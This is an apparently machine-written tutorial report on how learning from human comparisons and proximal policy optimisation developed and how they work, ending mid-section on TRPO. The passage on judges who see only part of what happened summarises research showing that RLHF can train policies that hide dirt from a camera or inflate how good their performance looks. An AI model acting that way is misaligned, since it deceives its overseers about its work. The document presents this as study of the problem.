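# Learning from human preference comparisons and proximal policy optimisation: how the two methods developed and came to train language models

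## Background: reinforcement learning, rewards and comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs and pick the best. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each output a score. Further training then adjusts the system so that its outputs score highly. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both went through this kind of training.

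Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for that last step, and for many years it was the usual one. It developed separately from learning from comparisons until 2019, when OpenAI researchers first used the two together on a language model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which came out a month before PPO, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing programs and simulated robots on human choices. They used two older algorithms, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the games. PPO's inventors tested it on tasks with ordinary programmed rewards.

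### The loop of observation, action and reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, without telling it which action was correct. The agent receives an observation from its environment and responds with an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward.

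Hopper, a robot in a physics simulator used in the 2017 experiments, will serve as the example. It has a torso on a single leg with three joints. Its observation at each step is a list of numbers giving the height of the torso, the angles of the joints and how fast each part is moving. Its action is three numbers, one for the turning force at each joint. Christiano and colleagues wanted it to do a backflip, land upright and do another.

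The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Hopper's policy is a neural network whose weights start out random, so at first the robot twitches and falls over. Because the policy gives probabilities instead of one fixed response, Hopper pushes off a little differently each time it is in a similar crouch, and so can learn which pushes work.

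A good push may earn nothing at the moment Hopper makes it, since the flip comes later. Training therefore judges an action by its return, the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, with distant rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 50 steps after the push adds about 0.61 to the push's return. Discounting also keeps the sum finite for a robot that never stops. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100.

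Return alone is a poor guide to whether an action was a good one, because some situations are better than others whatever the robot does next. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ captures this. It is the average return from situation $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$ from there on. A related quantity, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the average return when the agent takes action $a$ first and only then goes back to following $\pi$. The advantage is the difference between them, in the definition that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shares with most textbooks:

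$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The subtraction can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that Hopper is balanced in a crouch, where its present policy earns an average return of 5. A hard push earns 8, an advantage of 8 − 5 = +3, and a feeble hop earns 4, an advantage of −1. Now suppose that Hopper is toppling forward, where its average return is only 1, and that a quick correction of the leg earns 2, an advantage of +1. The hop earns a higher return than the correction, but the correction was a good decision and the hop a bad one, because only the correction did better than the average for its situation.

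Policy gradient methods, the family that includes TRPO, A2C and PPO, use the advantage to adjust the weights of the policy network. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative one less likely, with larger advantages producing larger changes. Subtracting the value does not bias the result. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that any baseline that depends only on the situation leaves the average update unchanged while making individual updates less noisy.

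In practice nobody knows $V^\pi$ exactly, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it from the returns that the agent actually earns. The simplest estimate of an advantage then needs only one step of experience:

$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic predicts 5 for the crouch and 8.1 for the position just after the push, and the push itself earns no reward, the estimate is 0 + 0.99 × 8.1 − 5, or about 3. Two of these three terms come from the critic's predictions, which are inaccurate early in training, so the estimate is biased. Counting several steps of real reward before using the critic's prediction reduces this bias, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, but makes the estimate noisier.

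### Why people compare clips

All of this requires a reward that is already defined. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but for a backflip, someone has to write a formula to calculate it.

A reward for a backflip can be written by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post on the same experiments, includes a formula for the Hopper robot that took the team two hours to write. It multiplies the torso's backward rotation speed by a factor that grows with the torso's height and, more weakly, with the joints' power output and the speed of backward travel. A robot trained on it did flip, but the team judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from human comparisons. This is not surprising, since no term in the formula concerns a clean landing or anything else a spectator would call good form. One could add such terms, but good form is hard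 to define in joint angles.

The backflip is a mild case, because the hand-written reward still produces a backflip, though a clumsy one. Christiano and colleagues also mention cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the formula would have to calculate how well the task was done from a robot's raw sensor readings. A rough substitute can do harm, because training finds whatever behaviour scores highest under the formula as written. A formula that measured only backward rotation, for instance, would reward a robot for flinging itself onto its back.

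When a person can perform the task, an agent can learn from demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward formula. Imitation learning trains the agent to copy the demonstrations, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain them. Demonstrating a flip with Hopper would be difficult, because its body is nothing like a human's and a person would have to set three turning forces many times a second. But the same person can see at a glance whether a flip was good. Human feedback is mainly useful for tasks like this, where people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily produce it.

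The most direct way to use that ability would be to have a person, rather than the environment, score every step, but this would take too much time. According to OpenAI, the backflip policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, which would take nearly two working weeks just to watch at normal speed. Christiano and colleagues estimated that other deep reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They wrote that they had to reduce the amount of human feedback by several orders of magnitude to make it practical.

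Scores are also hard to keep consistent. A rater who gives a clip 6 out of 10 when the robot can barely stand has to decide what a 6 means an hour later, when it can nearly flip. In their experience running the experiments, Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores, especially on the simulated robots. This is plausible, because a rater needs no scale to say which of two clips looks more like a backflip.

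### Learning the reward, then optimising it

Their solution was to have a person judge a very small sample of the behaviour and to train a reward model to judge the rest. Several research groups had already tried versions of this on much simpler tasks.

Hopper starts by moving at random. From time to time a person sees two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one that comes closer to a backflip. They can also call it a tie or decline to compare. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit the choices collected so far, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one clip to another depends on the difference between the clips' scores. Meanwhile the reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy as usual, using the reward model's output in place of the missing reward. As the policy improves, the person compares better clips, and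 the reward model learns to tell a decent flip from a good one.

The task took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Each comparison used two clips of one or two seconds each, so the judges saw between half an hour and an hour of footage, roughly 1% of the robot's 70 hours. The researchers judged the clips themselves and knew precisely what they wanted, so these figures are probably favourable.

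Reinforcement learning algorithms treat a reward learned from people like a programmed one, but the two differ in kind. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the word "reward" to psychologists' work on animal behaviour. They trace much of the method for adding up future rewards to control theory, where engineers minimise things like energy consumption and can say what the best result would be. That method assumes a stable reward function, in which the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. Human preferences change over time, people disagree, and a reward model that pools many raters' choices has no agreed optimum. These problems hardly matter when the task is a backflip, but they matter much more when the outputs are answers to questions.

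### Language models as policies

A language model is already a policy before any reinforcement learning, if we treat the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write an answer, the program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of the complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

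Lambert sets out the main ways in which training a language model differs from training Hopper. There is hardly any environment, since the next situation is just the old text with one more token on the end. The prompt comes from a dataset, and the episode ends when the answer is complete. The reward model normally gives the finished answer a single score, which may cover hundreds of actions, and most implementations don't discount rewards ($\gamma = 1$). Some treat the entire answer as one action. Hopper's policy also began with random weights, whereas a language model has already learned to write from an enormous quantity of text before reinforcement learning starts.

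It therefore has something to lose. A reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that chases its scores too far may end up writing high-scoring nonsense. Developers need a measure of how far the model has moved from where it began, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of outcomes $x$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

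The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a model gave "yes" and "no" equal chances of coming next before training, and gives "yes" a 90% chance afterwards. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The tokens' contributions add up over a whole answer, so an average of 0.1 nats per token makes 10 nats in 100 tokens. At 10 nats, a typical answer from the trained model is around 22,000 times as likely under that model as under the original.

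KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a true distance. In the yes-or-no example, swapping them changes the result from 0.37 to 0.51. People often call it "KL distance" anyway, and Lambert corrected one of his own lectures for using the term.

This report discusses two uses of KL divergence. TRPO limits the divergence between the policy before and after each update, to keep any single update from going badly wrong. RLHF for language models adds a penalty on the divergence between the model in training and the reference model, a frozen copy made at the start of training. This penalty restrains the total drift over the run, which can be large even when each update is small.

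### Timeline

- 1952: Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry publish their model of paired comparisons.
- 1992: Ronald Williams publishes REINFORCE, an early policy gradient method.
- 2015: John Schulman and colleagues publish TRPO.
- June 2017: OpenAI and DeepMind researchers publish their experiments on learning from human preferences.
- July 2017: Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI publish PPO.
- 2019: Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI train a language model with PPO against a reward model learned from human choices.
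- 2022: OpenAI introduces InstructGPT and, in November, ChatGPT.
- 2024 onwards: Policy gradient methods without a critic, among them RLOO and GRPO, spread in the training of language models.

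## How a reward is computed from comparisons

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a numerical reward, but a comparison only records which item a person preferred. The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that every item has a true strength, that people perceive this strength with some random error, and that they prefer whichever item seems stronger at the time. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the true strengths and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ the errors, a person prefers item 1 when $\lambda_1 + \epsilon_1 > \lambda_2 + \epsilon_2$. The probability of this depends only on the difference between the strengths and on how the errors vary.

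Thurstone assumed errors that follow the bell curve. Ernst Zermelo, who wanted to rate chess players, published a different formula in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each item a positive worth $w$ and makes its chance of winning proportional to that worth:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{w_1}{w_1 + w_2}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". If we write each worth as the exponential of a score, $w = e^{R}$, and divide top and bottom by $e^{R_1}$, we get the logistic function of the score difference, written $\sigma$:

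$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}} = \sigma(R_1 - R_2)$$

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen ways to derive this formula. One uses Thurstone's model with a different error distribution, the Gumbel, which arises when a perception reflects the largest of many small stimuli instead of their average. Another starts from the rule that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1 and B to C at 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. Only the Bradley–Terry formula satisfies this rule for all items. In practice, Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model usually give very similar fits.

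To use the formula on clips of behaviour, Christiano and colleagues had the reward model give a reward $\hat{r}$ to every step, based on the observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$. The score of a clip is the sum over its steps:

$$R = \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t, a_t)$$

The sum has no discount factor, which amounts to assuming that the judge doesn't care when in the clip the good moments come. A language model's answer normally gets a single score, so no sum is needed.

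### The loss and its gradient

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the reward model's predictions fit people's choices. For one comparison it is

$$L = -\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) - \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)$$

Here $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the person chose clip 1, the reverse if they chose clip 2, and both are 0.5 for a tie. The loss excludes pairs that the person declined to compare.

Suppose the rewards in one Hopper clip add up to 2 and those in another add up to 1. The model predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 0.73. If the person agrees, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If they choose the second clip, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. If they call it a tie, the loss is 0.81, but it would have been 0.69 if the model had given both clips the same total reward.

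Write $p$ for the probability that the model gave to the clip the person chose. The loss changes with the two scores as follows:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial R_{\text{chosen}}} = -(1 - p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial R_{\text{rejected}}} = 1 - p$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen clip's score up and the rejected clip's score down by equal amounts. In the example, the push is 0.27 if the person chooses the clip that the model scored higher and 0.73 if they choose the other. A choice that the model already predicted with near certainty hardly changes the model. With a score gap of 5, the push is less than 0.01 if the person chooses the higher-scored clip.

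Each comparison pushes the rewards of all the steps in a clip equally, because every step counts equally in the sum. If a clip with a strong take-off and a clumsy landing wins, the rewards for both the take-off and the landing go up. The network can learn to reward them differently only over many comparisons, as clumsy landings appear in losing clips.

This procedure is well justified if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. In that case, the log-odds of each choice equal the difference in true reward, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that the scores with the lowest possible loss reproduce those differences. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), a reward is easier to learn when it separates the options by a wide margin.

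### Choosing the best of four, and ranking

Reading a long article takes more time than choosing between two summaries of it, so it makes sense to show more than two. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people four outputs for each prompt and asked for the best. If $r(x, y_i)$ is the score of output $y_i$ for prompt $x$, and the person chose output $b$, the loss is

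$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i} e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which must be a slip, since minimising that version would teach the model to predict the wrong choices. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the chances of being chosen are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. If the person picks the first output, its score gets an upward push of 0.39, and the other scores get downward pushes that total 0.39, split in proportion to their chances.

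The ratio between the first two outputs is still $e$ to 1, as it would be if they were the only options. The psychologist Duncan Luce made this an axiom in 1959, but warned that it might fail for complex choices that people make in stages. It also fails when two options are nearly identical. Suppose people divide evenly between a terse summary and a detailed one, and we add a copy of the terse one with one word changed. The formula gives each summary a third of the choices, but the detailed one would probably keep its half and the two terse ones would split the other half.

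The Plackett–Luce model treats a full ranking as a series of such choices, in which the person picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. For three outputs with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance that the person ranks them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. One can also break a ranking into pairs and use the ordinary loss. Four items make six pairs, but these contain less information than six independent comparisons, because a single misreading can affect several of them.

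### What comparisons cannot determine

The formula uses only the differences between scores. If we added 100 to every score, all the predicted probabilities would stay the same, so we couldn't tell the two sets of scores apart, however many comparisons we collected. With language models, people compare answers to the same prompt, so we could even add a different constant for each prompt without changing any prediction. Developers therefore choose the zero point by convention. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and scaled their reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original language model's outputs.

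Such a constant is harmless if every episode has the same length, but it can be disastrous if the agent affects when the episode ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to every reward, the agent gains 1 point per step instead, so its best policy is never to reach the goal. Both rewards fit comparisons between clips of equal length equally well. In their grid-world tasks, the summed-reward model failed badly until they added a stopgap for this problem. They suggest that the problem may also be one reason why other researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, made all episodes the same length. A language model that gets one score per finished answer avoids the problem, but a reward for each token would bring it back,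 because a constant added per token favours either long answers or short ones.

The scale of the scores is also a matter of convention. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry from a more general model in which the noise in people's judgements has an adjustable spread, and Bradley–Terry is the case where the spread equals 1. Doubling both the scores and the spread would leave every prediction as it was. A gap of 1 therefore means that people choose the better item 73% of the time, and has no fixed meaning as an amount of quality. Where everyone always makes the same choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. (Christiano and colleagues limited this by assuming that some answers are random.)

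Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change which policy earns the most reward. The scale matters when training adds a penalty for drifting from the reference model, because doubling every score then has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what would remain uncertain about the reward function even with unlimited data. It groups reward functions that would produce the same data. If every reward function in a group leads to the same trained policy, the ambiguity does no harm.

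How fully comparisons determine a reward depends on what judges compare. Suppose that judges compare every possible stretch of behaviour, including stretches of different lengths, and make errors exactly as the logistic formula predicts, with a known amount of noise. The comparisons then determine the reward of every transition that can occur. They even fix the constant that could otherwise be added to every reward, because comparing one step with no steps shows whether that step's reward is above zero. If judges compare only complete episodes, rewards can still move earlier or later within an episode without affecting the comparisons, as long as every episode's total changes by the same amount. This ambiguity, called potential shaping, doesn't change which policies are best.

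Judges who never make mistakes reveal less about the reward than judges who sometimes do. A noisy judge picks the worse option more often when the two options are close in reward, so the frequency of mistakes shows how large the difference is. A perfect judge reveals only the order of the options, which isn't enough to determine the best policy when outcomes depend on chance. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0 and a gamble has equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A perfect judge of outcomes ranks the prize above safety and safety above the loss in both cases, so the comparisons can't show whether to gamble.

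Noise solves this problem in theory more than in practice. Under the logistic formula, a judge would wrongly prefer safety to the prize about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11, and about once in 8,000 if it were 9. No one collects enough comparisons of a single pair to tell these rates apart. Skalse and colleagues note that their result requires infinite data and exactly the right kind of noise.

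They also found that a learned reward can be unreliable in a new environment. Comparisons made in a simulator don't constrain the reward for transitions that cannot happen there, so if one of those transitions can happen in the real world, its reward is arbitrary. The problem is worse for rewards learned from demonstrations, because even a change in how likely each outcome is can leave the affected rewards unconstrained.

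Writing text involves little randomness of the kind in the gamble, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same next text. So for a language model that answers single prompts, the harmful ambiguities are mostly in the reward's scale and in its value on kinds of text that nobody compared.

### Do people add up rewards?

Knox and colleagues doubt the assumption made so far, that people compare clips by the reward collected in them. They imagine two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car narrowly avoids a crash and is only scraped. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the first has the higher summed reward, but most people would surely prefer the second.

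Their alternative is that people judge by regret, meaning how far each action fell short of the best one available:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

$V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the value functions of an optimal policy. An optimal action has zero regret. The chance of preferring clip 1 is $\sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)$, the same logistic formula applied to regret. In theory, unlimited preferences of this kind are always enough to identify the optimal policies, including in the gamble and in tasks of varying length.

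To see which formula better fits people's choices, they taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, earning 50 dollars for reaching its destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 participants. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, against 0.69 for tossing a coin. These losses correspond to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret fits better, but both formulas predict individual choices poorly. With small sets of comparisons, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often, while with large sets both models did.

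The regret model is also much harder to use, because regret depends on the best possible policy, which changes every time the learned reward changes. Approximating regret was feasible on a small grid, but nobody has an easy way to do it for a large language model.

A year later, some of the same researchers found that the usual method might work even if people do judge by regret (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*). The reward model assumes that people compare summed rewards. The formulas for regret and summed reward differ only in what they add up, so if people judge by regret, the network learns the advantage of each action under the best policy, and its users mistake this for a reward. An agent that maximises this "reward" still ends up with an optimal policy, because the best action in every situation has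 an advantage of 0 and all others are negative. In the researchers' grid worlds, the agent even learned faster than with the true reward, since each step's advantage already takes account of what will follow.

Errors in the learned numbers cause the trouble. If the steps of some loop add up to slightly more than 0, the agent can circle forever instead of finishing its task. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the agent will end the episode even when it should continue. The researchers reduced these errors, but didn't remove them, by letting clips run past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for each step after it. They warn against concluding that the summed-reward model is safe.

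For a language model that gives one answer to one prompt, it makes no difference whether raters judge by reward or by regret. Both answers start from the same prompt and end the episode, so they differ in regret by as much as they differ in reward. The distinction matters in a conversation, where a clarifying question may be useless as an answer but valuable for what comes next. A rater who gives it credit for that is judging by something like regret. Developers of chat models have usually trained the model on each reply as if it were the last, which Knox and colleagues call an unexplained choice if the score is a reward. The choice makes sense if the score is an advantage, because an advantage already includes the reply's effect on later rewards.

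Another option is to keep the formula and change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught some participants in the delivery game to calculate summed reward and others to calculate regret. Both groups' choices fitted their assigned formula better than an untrained group's did. The choices of people taught regret also produced better policies, but those of people taught summed reward produced comparatively poor ones. When people trained on the delivery game were tested on a new game with a spaceship, only the training in summed reward carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring. Rewording the question that participants answered also helped, but only for some formulas in some settings. Training raters therefore looks feasible for simple criteria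 such as summed reward, but less so for regret, which fits people's untrained choices better.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

A judge can only compare what they see. If a cleaning robot sweeps dirt to a place the camera doesn't cover, the person watching will score the room as clean, and the reward model will learn to do the same. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a judge whose choices follow the logistic formula, applied to what the judge believes happened. They prove that, under certain conditions, RLHF is certain to produce a policy that makes its performance look better than it is, does extra work just to make a good impression, or both. A robot with the second kind of policy might waste time carrying every piece of rubbish past the camera.

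More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because the judge's choices accurately reflect a mistaken belief. It can help to know exactly what the judge sees and build that into the reward model. Lang and colleagues show that the comparisons then sometimes determine the true return up to a constant. In other realistic cases, several returns would explain the same choices, and no analysis of the data can identify the true one.

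### Cycles and disagreement

A single score puts all items in order, so it can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. People sometimes choose this way, as Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments showed. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to people judging different pairs by different qualities. A reader might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its brevity.

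Bradley–Terry can fail even when preferences don't form a cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that scores can fit perfectly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. Suppose that people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. A perfect fit would then require them to prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 60% and each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores predict about 61%, 61% and 72%, which preserves the order but gets all three probabilities wrong. When raters notice different features in different pairs, the best-fitting scores can even reverse the order that people would give after careful thought.

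Comparisons that pass the test may still not reflect quality. If people consistently prefer familiar formats or short answers, their comparisons satisfy the condition, and the reward model will learn to reward those features as if they were quality.

When raters disagree, their pooled preferences can form a cycle even if each rater is consistent. If three raters rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model trained on their pooled choices gives all three answers the same score, although no rater thinks they are equally good.

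One of the two main responses to cyclic preferences is to keep the scores and add a term for the cycles. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) does this for paired comparisons in general. But a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needs one number for each output, so it could use only the scores from such a model.

The other response is to give up the reward. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, a network takes two answers and predicts directly which one people will prefer, and its predictions don't have to form a ranking. Training becomes a game between two policies, and the goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three raters above, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. This method handles cycles, but it is less simple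 than maximising a fixed score.

Pooled comparisons do not show which people prefer which answers. If 60% of people always want a short answer and 40% always want a long one, the comparisons look the same as if everyone wavered and picked the short answer 60% of the time. In both cases the reward model scores short answers 0.4 higher, and a policy that simply maximises the score will always give short answers. This suits the wavering population tolerably, but in the divided population it always fails the 40% who want long answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify such hidden groups, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. With rankings, a developer can fit a separate set of preferences for each group, but still has to decide whose preferences a shared model should follow.

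## How proximal policy optimisation works

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts a policy to earn more reward, whether a programmer wrote the reward function or a network learned it from comparisons. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, takes many small training steps on that batch, then discards it and collects another. Much of PPO's design is meant to keep those steps from ruining the policy. Its parts come from earlier methods, so this section starts with those.

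### The policy gradient

Write $\theta$ for the policy's weights. Training needs to know how the average return changes with $\theta$, but the weights don't appear in the reward. They only affect how often each action happens. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to get a gradient anyway. For a single decision in which action $a$ earns $R(a)$,

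$$\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) R(a) = \sum_a R(a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, R(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

The second step holds because the gradient of $\log \pi$ is $\nabla \pi / \pi$. The right-hand side is an average over the actions the policy takes, so we can estimate it by letting the agent act and multiplying each reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the action that produced it. Williams called algorithms of this form REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability.

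The same trick works for whole episodes. An episode's probability is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on $\theta$. Hopper can therefore learn without any model of the physics. Leaving discounting aside, the gradient of the expected return $J$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

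Here $A_t$ is the advantage of the action taken at step $t$. The formula is one form of the policy gradient theorem. Replacing the advantage with the return gives the same average gradient. Williams also covered episodes with a single reward at the end, which multiplies the gradients of all the steps. This case applies to a language model that gets one score per answer.

The estimates are right on average, but a single one can be very far off. In the earlier example, a hard push from the crouch returned 8, a feeble hop returned 4, and the policy averaged 5, so it must have chosen the push 25% of the time. Suppose one weight controls this probability through a logistic function. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to that weight is 0.75 for the push and −0.25 for the hop. Multiplying by the returns gives an update of +6 after a push and −1 after a hop. The average update, 0.25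 × 6 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, correctly favours the push. But the robot hops three times out of four, and each time the update makes hopping more likely. If every return were 100 higher, the two updates would be +81 and −26, and their average would still be 0.75.

With a baseline of 5, the updates become +2.25 and +0.25. Their average is still 0.75, but both are now in the right direction, and their standard deviation has fallen from 3.0 to 0.9. The baseline doesn't change the average update because the log-probability gradients average to zero (0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0). Williams allowed for a baseline and gave a running average of past rewards as an example, but his analysis didn't show how to tell a good baseline from a poor one.

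### Many steps on one batch

REINFORCE uses each batch for only one step, because its formula averages over the current policy's actions and, after that step, the batch comes from an older policy. Using each batch only once wastes data, which may be hard to collect.

The obvious remedy, taking more steps on the same batch, works badly with the usual objective. Programmers usually compute the policy gradient by having software maximise the average of $\hat{A}_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which has the right gradient at the first step. But suppose the batch contains a hop with an advantage of −1. Its term is 0.29 when the hop has a probability of 75%, 4.6 at 1%, and 13.8 at one in a million. The term grows without limit as the probability shrinks, so the optimiser can keep raising the average by making a single bad hop less likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found in *Proximal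 Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated steps on this objective often led to "destructively large policy updates".

A bad update does more damage in reinforcement learning than in ordinary supervised learning, where the dataset is fixed, because the policy collects its own training data. If an update makes Hopper fall over immediately, the next batch will consist of falls and contain very little information about how to flip.

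### The surrogate objective

To take several steps safely, one needs to estimate how good a changed policy would be before running it. The basis for this is an identity that Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used to compare a new policy $\pi'$ with an old one $\pi$:

$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

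To get the new policy's return, we run the new policy, add up the *old* policy's advantages along the way, and add the total to the old policy's return. This works because each advantage is, on average, the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, minus the value of the present one. When we add these up, the values cancel between neighbouring steps, leaving the new policy's return minus the value of the starting situation.

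A new policy therefore can't be worse than the old one if its average advantage is zero or more in every situation. Policy iteration, a classic method, relies on this by always switching to the action with the highest advantage. Performance never falls when the values are exact and stored in a table, but *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) explains that errors in a neural network's values often make the method choose the wrong action.

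The identity needs data from the new policy, which nobody has yet. Kakade and Langford's surrogate objective uses the situations that the old policy visited instead, and corrects only for the change in how often each action is chosen. For a batch of data, and leaving out constants, it is

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\rho_t(\theta)\, \hat{A}_t\right], \qquad \rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

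Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the batch, and $\rho_t$ is the probability ratio. Suppose an update raises the chance of a hard push from 25% to 50%. The ratio is 2 for pushes, which had an advantage of +3, and 0.67 for hops, which had an advantage of −1. The surrogate is 0.25 × 2 × 3 − 0.75 × 0.67 × 1 = 1. If the robot goes back to its old policy afterwards, its average return from the crouch rises by exactly this amount, from 5 to 6.

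If the robot keeps following the new policy, the surrogate can be wrong because the robot ends up in different situations. A robot that pushes harder spends more time high in the air, where the old policy seldom went and the batch has few examples. This doesn't matter for a tiny update, because the surrogate has the same gradient as the true return at the old policy. But the gradient alone doesn't show how large an update is safe.

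Kakade and Langford answered this for a special kind of update. Their method, conservative policy iteration, follows the new policy with probability $\alpha$ at each step and the old one otherwise. They proved that the surrogate overestimates the new return by at most a constant times $\alpha^2$. Roughly speaking, the surrogate correctly accounts for the first departure from the old policy and is inaccurate only when there are two or more. Halving $\alpha$ halves the predicted gain but quarters the possible error, so a small enough $\alpha$ always yields an improvement if one is possible. These mixtures are awkward with neural networks because every update adds another network to store and run.

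### Trust region policy optimisation

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any pair of policies, with the KL divergence in place of $\alpha^2$:

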